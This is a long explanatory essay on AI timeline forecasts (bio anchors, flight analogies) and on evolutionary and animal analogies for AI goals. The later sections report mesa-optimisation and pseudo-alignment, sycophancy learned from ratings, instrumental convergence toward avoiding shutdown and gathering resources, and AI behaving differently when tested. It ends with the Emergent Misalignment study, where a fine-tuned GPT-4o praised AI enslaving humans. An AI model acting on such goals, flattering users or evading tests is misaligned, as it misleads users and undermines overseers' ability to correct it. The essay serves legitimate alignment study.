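Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec reply that the estimate could be off by a factor of 1,000 without much harm, because computing power grows that much in ten years. In any forecast based on exponential growth, a huge error in the target produces a fairly small error in the date.

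Later estimates for the brain were mostly higher. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put it at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. One of his methods was to count signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times per second, which makes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for each signal, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. This gives

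10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Joe Carlsmith's main estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough, given the right software. The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, largely because nobody knows how much of what happens at a synapse a computer would have to reproduce.

### Six anchors for training

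These figures describe running a brain, but an AI system also has to learn. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) therefore estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). According to a summary of her method by the research organisation Epoch AI, this means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. For the first estimate, she used six anchors and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

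| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP for training | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
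| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that training would take more than any of the anchors implied.

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 32 years, or a billion seconds:

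10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra raised this figure a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3 had already learned from about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and because babies may be born with knowledge that a network has to acquire. She also drew on a brief comparison by the researcher Paul Christiano, which found that human technologies cost roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. Finally, she lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could easily afford in 2020, since somebody would probably have built a transformative model already if one were that cheap. This moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

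For the evolution anchor, she assumed that our average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode's. Nematodes are tiny worms, and about 10²¹ of them are alive at any time. If each performs 10⁴ FLOP per second, all of them together perform 10²⁵. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Evolution probably used far more computation than engineers need. Cotra points out that training AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took less computation than the world's animals performed in one second. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

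The three horizon anchors, which together have most of the weight, use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × N.

F is how much computation the model does while taking in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. N is the number of examples the model needs, which she estimated from how existing networks behave as they grow. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. When the task is to predict the next word, the answer comes at once, but a model that is learning to run a company might have to wait years. Her short-horizon median corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ examples of 32 seconds each:

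10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP.

Cotra named H as her largest source of uncertainty. She thought any value from one second to several years was plausible, and this range alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 10 million.

Biology therefore supplies only part of each estimate. A brain's speed goes into F, but N comes from artificial networks, and H comes from a judgment about which tasks would transform the economy.

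### From computation to a date

The second half of the forecast concerns effective compute, which is the computation a developer can use for training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If an improved algorithm does the same job with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. Together these give yearly growth of about

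1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5.

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range is about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would close that gap in about 31 years, in 2051. In her full model, spending rose quickly before 2025 and she put ceilings on prices, spending and algorithmic gains, but the answer was much the same. She gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

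### The objection from unknown knowledge

Yudkowsky thinks that this kind of forecast cannot work, whichever biological quantity it starts from. On his account, the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

1. how much computing power is available
2. how much people know about building minds
3. how much computing power it takes to build a mind at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can graph the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and we know almost nothing about the third. The brain shows how much computation one design needs, but natural selection produced that design by methods very unlike engineering. Depending on how much they know, engineers could build an equally capable mind with less computation or fail with far more.

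Yudkowsky uses the brain's 20 watts to show what is wrong with forecasting AI by matching the brain's resources. Nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that matching computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how each uses it.

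This is right about the link between brains and networks, but computation has one advantage over energy as a measure. AI developers have found that a network's performance improves in a fairly regular way as they train it with more computation. We have no similar relation for converting an amount of computation in a brain into an amount in a network. Cotra's adjustments by factors of ten and a thousand were judgments about that unknown conversion rate.

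Yudkowsky also argues that these forecasts are more likely to overestimate the computation AI requires than to underestimate it. People rarely lose knowledge of how to build AI, so the computation needed by the most efficient known method falls over time. In about 2006, somebody on the internet calculated that evolution had used some 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky says he dismissed this at the time as a ludicrous overestimate because 10⁴³ was the number of operations needed to build a mind without any idea how to design one, though he did not know which better method would come along.

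Cotra did allow for better algorithms by assuming that they improve at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky doubts that such a rate can represent new ideas. If efficiency has doubled every two to three years, researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. He also expected people to look for methods that need less computation rather than wait 30 years until they could afford one that needs more.

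In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method but still finds it useful. If evolution's blind search produced general intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers who can aim at a target should not need more. The argument for this upper limit doesn't assume that engineers will copy evolution, and Yudkowsky's point about growing knowledge supports it. But the limit is less secure than it looks, because the 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only what happened inside nervous systems. An engineer who had to repeat evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment or find some substitute for it.

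### What six years of data showed

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the forecast with what happened. He thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and that most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He blames the assumed growth rate, not the anchors. Using figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data, he reports that effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year, when Cotra and a later model by Tom Davidson had assumed 3.6. (Cotra's long-run rates, as Epoch AI gives them, come to only 2.5. The faster growth she expected before 2025 may explain part of the difference.)

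At a constant rate of growth, the time it takes to cross a gap is

years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(yearly growth).

For a gap of 12 orders of magnitude,

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, and 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

With a 2020 start, the faster growth rate moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. A tenfold error in the anchor changes the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and 1.0 year at the faster one. Cotra would have had to misjudge the amount of computation by a factor of several hundred thousand to shift the date as much as the error in the growth rate did.

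Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had assumed they would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about 3 times as efficient. She had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019 researchers could match its performance with one forty-fourth of the computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet aim at it directly. Even without this adjustment, the AlexNet trend comes to only 1.7 times a year. According to Alexander, image recognition had become an easy task with little left to improve, and algorithms improve much faster on the hardest tasks.

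Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and complained that she had studied the wrong things. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, later of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that algorithms would probably improve faster than she assumed. He also criticised her for using single values for such important quantities, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. She had given less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect.

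Alexander adds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the result, but keeping only some of the others would, as separate calculations for each of the six show.

| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Years from 2020 at 3.6 times a year | Years from 2020 at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 14 | 8 |
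| Genome | 10.5 | 19 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 18 | 32 | 17 |

A forecaster who had guessed the growth rate correctly would have predicted transformative AI for 2025 using only the lifetime anchor, or for 2037 using only the evolution anchor. The anchors mattered little because Cotra averaged over so many of them, and because fast growth covers a range of 13 orders of magnitude in about 12 years.

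The retrospective partly supports Yudkowsky. Cotra was badly wrong about one quantity, the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said nobody knew how to graph. But researchers have since quantified it, and Alexander sees no new idea since 2020 that broke the trends in the way Yudkowsky expected. The nearest candidate came in 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation while working on an answer, but Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain the forecast's error. He credits Yudkowsky with a different argument, that AI would arrive before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones.

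Alexander also thinks that recent evidence rules out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can now do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, without being human-level AI. But this confuses the length of the tasks a model can do after training with Cotra's H, which is how long the model must wait for feedback during training. Language models train mostly by predicting the next token, with feedback at every step, so their success at longer tasks suggests that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones, which counts in favour of the short-horizon anchor.

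The method is still unproven, because the event it was meant to predict has not clearly happened. Alexander wrote that human-level AI had not yet arrived, and people still disagree about what would count. Cotra's standard is more demanding than most, since she associated transformative AI with world economic growth rising from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. When Crox put the new growth figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030, which Alexander says matches current opinion. But current opinion is also a forecast and could be wrong too.

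If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since 2020, it passed the median for the lifetime anchor in 2025 without transforming the economy. At this rate, it would reach the short-horizon median in about 2028 and pass the last of the anchors in the late 2030s, or later if growth slows. Each anchor it passes without transforming the economy makes the lower estimates less likely.

### Birds, engines and the complexity of the brain

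Many people think these dates are too early because the brain is much more complicated than an artificial network. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build.

He asks what the brain would look like if building AI were easy. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained ten times as long, would be enough. Evolution would still not have produced that network. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and an animal with a childhood ten times longer would probably be eaten before it grew up. Natural selection would favour small brains full of instincts and special mechanisms, which is what we find. Some of that machinery may be there to make animals want to survive and reproduce, rather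 than to make them intelligent.

Bayes's rule puts this more exactly. When we observe that the brain is complex, the odds that AI is easy to build change by the factor

Pr(complex brain | AI is easy) / Pr(complex brain | AI is hard).

If the brain would almost certainly be complex whether AI is easy or hard, the Bayes factor is close to 1. For example, if the probability of a complex brain is 0.95 when AI is easy and 1 when it is hard, someone who began with a 50 per cent chance that AI is easy would end with just under 49 per cent.

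Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, such as how they soar without flapping or steer without crashing. Engineers built aeroplanes before they could answer all of these questions, and some aspects of flapping flight are still poorly understood.

Kokotajlo suspected that the real obstacle to powered flight had been the engine's power relative to its weight. After starting the essay, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for other engines of the period. The ratio had improved steadily, and the first aeroplanes flew at about the time it matched that of birds. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights' insights and wind-tunnel experiments determined who invented the aeroplane,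 but not the decade in which it was invented. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, much cruder designs would have flown.

Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, most of the figures for steam engines use the weight of the whole locomotive, and the figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo thinks none of this changes the overall picture. The figure for muscle would have to be wrong by a large factor to change it, and he was willing to double or halve that figure.

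The comparison with flight has a good governing relation, because birds and aeroplanes obey the same law. In steady, level flight the wings must provide lift equal to the weight, and the engine or muscles must overcome the drag. So

power / weight = speed / (lift / drag).

A machine that weighs 3,300 newtons, flies at 13 metres per second and has six times as much lift as drag needs about 7,150 watts, whether it has feathers or a propeller. The power-to-weight ratio therefore mattered, and a bird's ratio was a sensible guide to what an aeroplane would need.

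Nobody has a corresponding equation for intelligence. Kokotajlo proposes that size and training time are the key variables, and that human-level AI should follow within a few years once networks match a human brain trained for a human lifetime. On Cotra's figures, developers have already passed that point in total computation. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with 10²⁴ for a human lifetime. They have not passed it in size if we count a parameter as a synapse, since the brain has 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses and a model with a few trillion parameters is much smaller. Kokotajlo deliberately left open how to measure the milestone, so people can disagree about whether the prediction has failed or the milestone hasn't been reached yet.

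He calls flight weak evidence and asks for a study of other cases in which people tried to build something that already existed in nature. Moravec's forecast failed even though the hardware arrived early, which suggests why one case is not enough.

### Repairing the sceptics' argument

Kokotajlo does not claim that differences between brains and networks never matter. He objects to arguments that point to some property X of the brain, note that engineers can't reproduce it, and conclude that AI is far off. To work, such an argument has to show two things:

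1. Transformative AI needs X.
2. Engineers will not get X soon after they have enough size and training time.

Flight shows how each part can fail. Birds use much less energy than aeroplanes, but aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency. Aeroplanes did need to be controlled in the air, but engineers quickly worked out how to do this once they had good engines.

His main example is learning from little data. Existing networks need far more examples than people do, but this alone doesn't show that AI is far off, because plenty of data exists for jobs such as answering calls or driving lorries. In a better version of the argument, transformative AI would have to run companies or design new chips, where examples are few, mistakes are expensive, and the world may have changed by the time a slow learner has learned enough. Its other premises are that larger networks learn more efficiently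 but would still fall short of people even if they were a few orders of magnitude larger, and that decades of research have not solved the problem.

Kokotajlo thinks this argument has the right form, but he doubts some of its premises. The first premise has become harder to defend since he wrote, because language models can already do a good deal of programming despite needing so much text to learn from. It is still unclear whether they could run a company without learning faster.

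His two conditions also apply to the other brain mechanisms that sceptics mention. Someone who thinks networks need neuromodulators, for example, should name a task that is impossible without them and explain why engineers could not supply a substitute.

### The same history with a different lesson

Rodney Brooks also compares AI with flight in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Brooks is a roboticist who usually gives the latest dates in surveys about human-level AI, often ten or twenty times further off than the next latest. In his analogy, AI research from 1956 produced balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning was the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects enormous effects, like those of aeroplanes, which changed war, trade and ordinary travel within a few decades.

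But he places human-level intelligence on the Moon. Better aeroplanes will never get there, because wings need air. Engineers had to invent rockets, which work on different principles. He thinks we can't even say how hard the equivalent step will be for AI. For planets of the same density, gravity at the surface grows in proportion to the radius:

g = (4/3)πGρR,

where ρ is the density, R the radius and G a constant of nature. If the Earth were twice as wide, its gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit. Two hundred years ago nobody knew enough to say whether such rockets could reach the Moon, and Brooks thinks we know as little now about what human-level intelligence requires.

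Brooks acknowledges that he held his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them. The analogy explains his view clearly but adds no evidence for it. Whether he is right depends on whether reaching human-level intelligence is like flying farther or like reaching the Moon, and we can't learn that from the history of flight. One reader also objected that there is only empty space between an aeroplane and the Moon, while engineers can build many useful partial minds on the way to a complete one.

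Kokotajlo also assumes the answer by comparing human-level AI with the first flight rather than a Moon landing. But he offers more support for his choice, because he names the variables he thinks matter, and networks have improved as those variables increased.

### Evidence that would separate them

If Kokotajlo is right, the abilities that AI systems still lack should improve as developers make networks larger and train them more, even if the basic design stays much the same. On Brooks's view, at least one essential ability should stay well below the human level, however large the networks become, until somebody introduces a different principle.

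Researchers could test this by choosing an ability in advance, such as learning an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of experience. They would then train networks of one design with increasing amounts of computation and plot the results against human performance. A steady rise would support Kokotajlo, while a curve that stayed flat over several orders of magnitude would support Brooks, unless the researchers had measured the ability badly.

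Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new principle. Alexander treats models that use extra computation while answering as a bend in an existing trend, but someone who agrees with Brooks could call them the first example of a new principle. If people choose the label after seeing the results, they can make almost any outcome fit either view.

For the study that Kokotajlo asked for, researchers could take each natural ability that engineers have tried to reproduce and record when a machine first matched the biological quantity that seemed most important at the time, and how long it then took to get a working version. They would have to include failed attempts and identify the important quantity from what engineers wrote before they succeeded. Forecasters could then compare flight with the other cases to see whether the short wait after engines caught up with birds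 was typical.

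## What comparisons with evolution, animals and children show about AI behaviour

To predict how AI will behave, people often use biological comparisons other than the brain. Some researchers argue that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who want many other things, so a company that trains an AI for one goal may get a system that pursues a different one. Others compare AI to a chimpanzee in a family home, a dog or a child. These comparisons lead to very different expectations, and experiments on language models can now test some of those expectations.

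### The evolution argument

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Yet people want good food, friends and interesting work, and many use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch to illustrate a problem that could arise in AI.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because the person who designed it did the searching. Many trained networks are like the bottle cap, but a network could also learn to search, for example by comparing plans and choosing the best. There would then be two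 objectives. Programmers write the base objective, which gradient descent uses to choose between networks. They do not write the "mesa-objective", which the network uses to choose between plans.

Suppose engineers train a program by rewarding it for reaching doors in mazes where only the doors are red. A program whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things would get the same reward in every training maze, so training would not favour either one. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second program would skilfully find its way to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment.

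Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the best-known version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, sets out the reasoning:

1. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could have understood what winter is. Selection therefore favoured an instinct to hide nuts, not a plan to have descendants.
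2. Human tastes have a similar origin. It was easier for genes to link pleasure to sweetness than to a concept of nutrition.
3. Sweet foods used to be nourishing. Once people could manufacture food, the tastiest foods were often bad for them.
4. Gradient descent also strengthens whatever improves results most easily, whether or not it matches what the programmers had in mind. An AI may therefore acquire drives that fit its training signal only under training conditions.
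5. A much more capable AI would have new ways to satisfy those drives, as people did once they had food factories.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would probably pursue goals that seem strange and pointless to us, and that human extinction would be a side effect. They argue that this could happen even if the AI hated no one and its developers asked for nothing foolish.

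Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example from existing systems. Companies often train language models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate flattery highly. The goals "help the user" and "get the user to say you helped" fit such ratings equally well, just as doors and red things fit the maze rewards. They think this is partly why models flatter users, sometimes even users who are losing touch with reality.

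### Which part of biology corresponds to training

Critics mostly accept that people don't try to maximise copies of their genes, but many object to comparing natural selection with gradient descent. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, and a person's learning over a lifetime with the training of a network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The table extends both comparisons to a few more features.

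| In biology | In AI, if selection is like gradient descent | In AI, if lifetime learning is like gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing and revising the training code |
| Genome | The network's weights | The training code |
| Inborn rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness | The goals the AI acquires | The reward that engineers choose |
| Learning over a lifetime | Whatever the model works out during a task | Gradient descent |
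| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained model's behaviour | The trained model's behaviour |

The row on inborn rewards matters most for predicting what an AI will want. A sweet tooth corresponds to an unwanted goal inside the AI if gradient descent is like natural selection, but to the reward, which engineers set deliberately, if gradient descent is like lifetime learning. In the second case, we should look instead at what people learn to want as they grow up with such rewards.

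Byrnes expects people to design AGI's learning algorithm themselves rather than find it by automated search. He argues that engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied wings and air rather than breeding generations of machines. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks automated search is best for programs that need little computation but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises lorries in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run but rest on a few simple principles.

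Today's language models fit the evolution comparison better than the AGI that Byrnes expects does. Gradient descent finds the procedures inside them, researchers can explain only some of those procedures, and the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, much as a person's genes do. But people designed the transformer and the learning rule, unlike any part of the brain.

### Lifetime learning and sudden leaps

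Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also thinks lifetime learning is the better comparison. The evolution argument treats our ancestors' world as the training environment and the modern world as the place where people started to misbehave. Pope objects that nobody grew up in the ancestral world and then moved to the modern one. Our ancestors and we each learned from our own surroundings, which in machine learning terms makes us separate training runs. Similar systems trained on different data will unsurprisingly behave differently.

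Whether this objection works depends on the goal. Newborn babies already like sweet tastes, so people don't learn that preference from modern food. Selection produced it when sugar was scarce, and it still affects people now that sugar is cheap, which is the kind of mismatch Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Pope's account better fits goals that people learn, such as wanting to play the piano well.

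Pope's main target is Soares's prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. Supporters of this idea point out that human abilities grew explosively within a very short time by evolutionary standards. Pope explains the growth by culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small updates per second over a 20-year generation, that comes to

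2 × 630 million seconds ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

while natural selection makes one. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, and each update carries no more information than a step of selection, culture advances about 126,000 times as fast as selection. The explosion came when people became able to pass on their knowledge. AI developers have no comparable reserve to release, because they already put most of their computation into training the network.

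Pope challenges the analogy in a good way, because he identifies what caused the leap in humans and gives a reason to think that cause is missing in AI. If he is right, human history is no evidence that AI will make a similar leap. He accepts that AI could still improve very quickly in other ways, for example if AI systems take over the research or seek out their own training data.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection and gradient descent differ greatly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares how much information each can store. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each of which can take four values and so holds 2 bits:

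3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much as the human genome. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the genome's limited space is one reason some people are sincerely honest. Genes could not hold a complete guide to when lying is useful, and making people care about honesty was a simpler way to make them look trustworthy. Gradient descent can build far more patterns of behaviour into a model, so it depends less on this shortcut.

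Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training is unlikely to give an AI human-like friendliness. But an AI's extra capacity also lets developers train good behaviour in many more situations than genes could specify. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, biologists have not established why people became honest, so we can't conclude from this difference in capacity whether AI will be more or less trustworthy than people.

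Byrnes expects very difficult problems with an AI's goals whether we compare its training to evolution or to learning within a lifetime. A child whose parents praise good marks may come to love the subject, but may also come to love praise or learn to cheat.

### What the case of evolution can support

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. This is true, but a loss function has no goals either, and the evolution argument only requires a criterion that determines which variants survive.

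That criterion is harder to specify. "Leave more copies of your DNA" and "leave more copies of your genetic information in any form" fit the history of life equally well. If people one day replaced their bodies with computer simulations, they would fail by the first criterion but might succeed by the second. With about eight billion people alive, humans have been very successful by either criterion so far. However, birth rates in more than half of all countries are now too low to keep the population stable without immigration. Individuals clearly want things other than reproduction, but it is less clear how much this has reduced reproduction over human history.

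In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues make the modest claim that evolution is "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a system selected for achieving something must want that thing, and evolution provides one.

Human evolution provides much less evidence about how likely such a mismatch is in AI. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent chance that AI training usually produces serious mismatches and a 50 per cent chance that it rarely does. If human evolution was certain to produce a mismatch in the first case and 90 per cent likely to do so in the second, seeing the mismatch in humans raises the probability of the first case only from 50 to about 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but the change will be small whenever the causes of the human mismatch, such as our ancestors' inability to understand reproduction,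 would have been present regardless of how AI training turns out.

Natural selection and gradient descent both act on results in a limited range of conditions, so neither can distinguish between motives that produce the same results there. This shared fact meets Norton's demand for a fact that makes the source and the target behave alike, and it supports the conclusion that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good motives. The motive a system acquires depends on which is easiest for the learning process to find. Gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions, but this does not establish whether the simplest one is what the developers intended. The maze example makes the same point without relying on biology.

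### Breeding, wild animals and tigers

Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least up to present levels of human ability. He also thinks that if the friendliest and most capable people managed the breeding carefully, it might not fail until abilities were far beyond today's. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar case in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

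Defenders of the evolution argument reply that selection controls only what it tests. Tigers are bright orange, but deer have trouble telling orange from green, so the colour doesn't spoil a tiger's camouflage. Selection acted on how tigers look to their prey, so how they look to people could vary almost freely. Similarly, people bred bulldogs and pugs for flat faces, which make it hard for the dogs to breathe. Unlike AI developers, though, dog breeders start with an animal whose range of behaviour they know.

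Breeding is therefore a better comparison for how developers choose what to reward, but it doesn't show that they will get only the traits they choose. It is a reason to check traits that nobody selected for, since surprises are likely there.

Comparisons with evolution can also make AI look safer than it is. *The Selfish Machine* describes an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that AI has no reason to develop a human-like drive for dominance, because it won't be a product of natural selection. This removes one reason to expect such a drive, but the best-known reply, instrumental convergence, doesn't rely on evolution. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off and it has plenty of resources, so it may seek both without an inherited desire for power.

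### Why the chimpanzee and not the golden retriever?

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) lists ten comparisons from discussions of AI risk, including aliens, octopuses, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and the film *The Terminator*. He accepts that such comparisons can explain an idea, but complains that people mistake them for arguments and form a detailed picture of AI that nobody has justified.

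One of Barnett's examples comes from an interview in which Ajeya Cotra described people raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off their faces when it grows up. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Each shows one way an animal can turn out, and he sees no good reason to treat either as the natural model for AI. He makes the same complaint about people who compare AI to evolution rather than to lifetime learning.

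Several readers defended the chimpanzee comparison. One pointed out that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, each over a long time, so the retriever is the unusual case. Barnett replied that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, while nobody breeds chimpanzees for it. Chris Leong thought the comparison was a useful answer to people who expect AI to turn out well if we raise it like a child.

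Some evidence supports Leong's point about upbringing. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their own baby son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests but never learned to talk. The effect of good parenting depends on the dispositions a child inherits. An AI system inherits neither a human child's dispositions nor a chimpanzee's, so the example weakens the comparison with children but doesn't support the prediction that AI will turn on its owners.

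The reasons for an animal's behaviour are more informative than the choice of animal. Pet chimpanzees are dangerous because they are very strong and nobody has bred them to live with people. Retrievers are safe largely because people spent thousands of years breeding the dogs that behaved well around them. AI developers also select for good behaviour, so in this respect AI systems are more like retrievers. But breeders could watch dogs in the homes and fields where they would live, whereas developers have to train AI systems before giving them new kinds of work. Dogs also never became clever enough to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

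Barnett ended his essay by saying that he expected AI systems to be "born directly into our society", to share our concepts, and to help and befriend people. One commenter objected that this was an analogy with children, and that it made constant contact with AI sound reassuring. The commenter argued that the same contact would have sounded alarming if Barnett had begun by describing incomprehensible minds. Barnett replied that he had meant the passage to be evocative, not an argument, and added a note to the essay saying so. The distinction is fair, but the exchange shows how hard it is to describe future AI without a comparison.

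David Manheim argued that nobody can directly observe the AI systems that worry people most, because they do not exist yet. Barnett called his own picture of AI a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but Manheim thought this was itself reasoning by analogy, with more steps and less explanation. Leong suggested pairing each comparison with a rival one and explaining which is closer. Another commenter proposed treating analogies as weak evidence and letting a good model or a well-chosen reference class override them. Barnett similarly wants anyone who estimates a probability to look for all the relevant cases, not just the ones that suit them.

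Manheim is right that predictions about future AI systems need some assumption about what will stay the same. Existing AI systems are usually a better starting point for these predictions than animals, because researchers can change how the systems are trained and see what happens.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues report an experiment of this kind. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained to be helpful, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contain no statements about harming people.

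The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, the model praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or values. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers had chosen them partly because they produced striking answers. The rate was about 6 per cent on a broader set of questions that they fixed in advance. Neither figure is an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

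Two control experiments helped to identify the cause. Models trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user requested it for a class on security. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and it also mattered that the assistant seemed to be deceiving the user.

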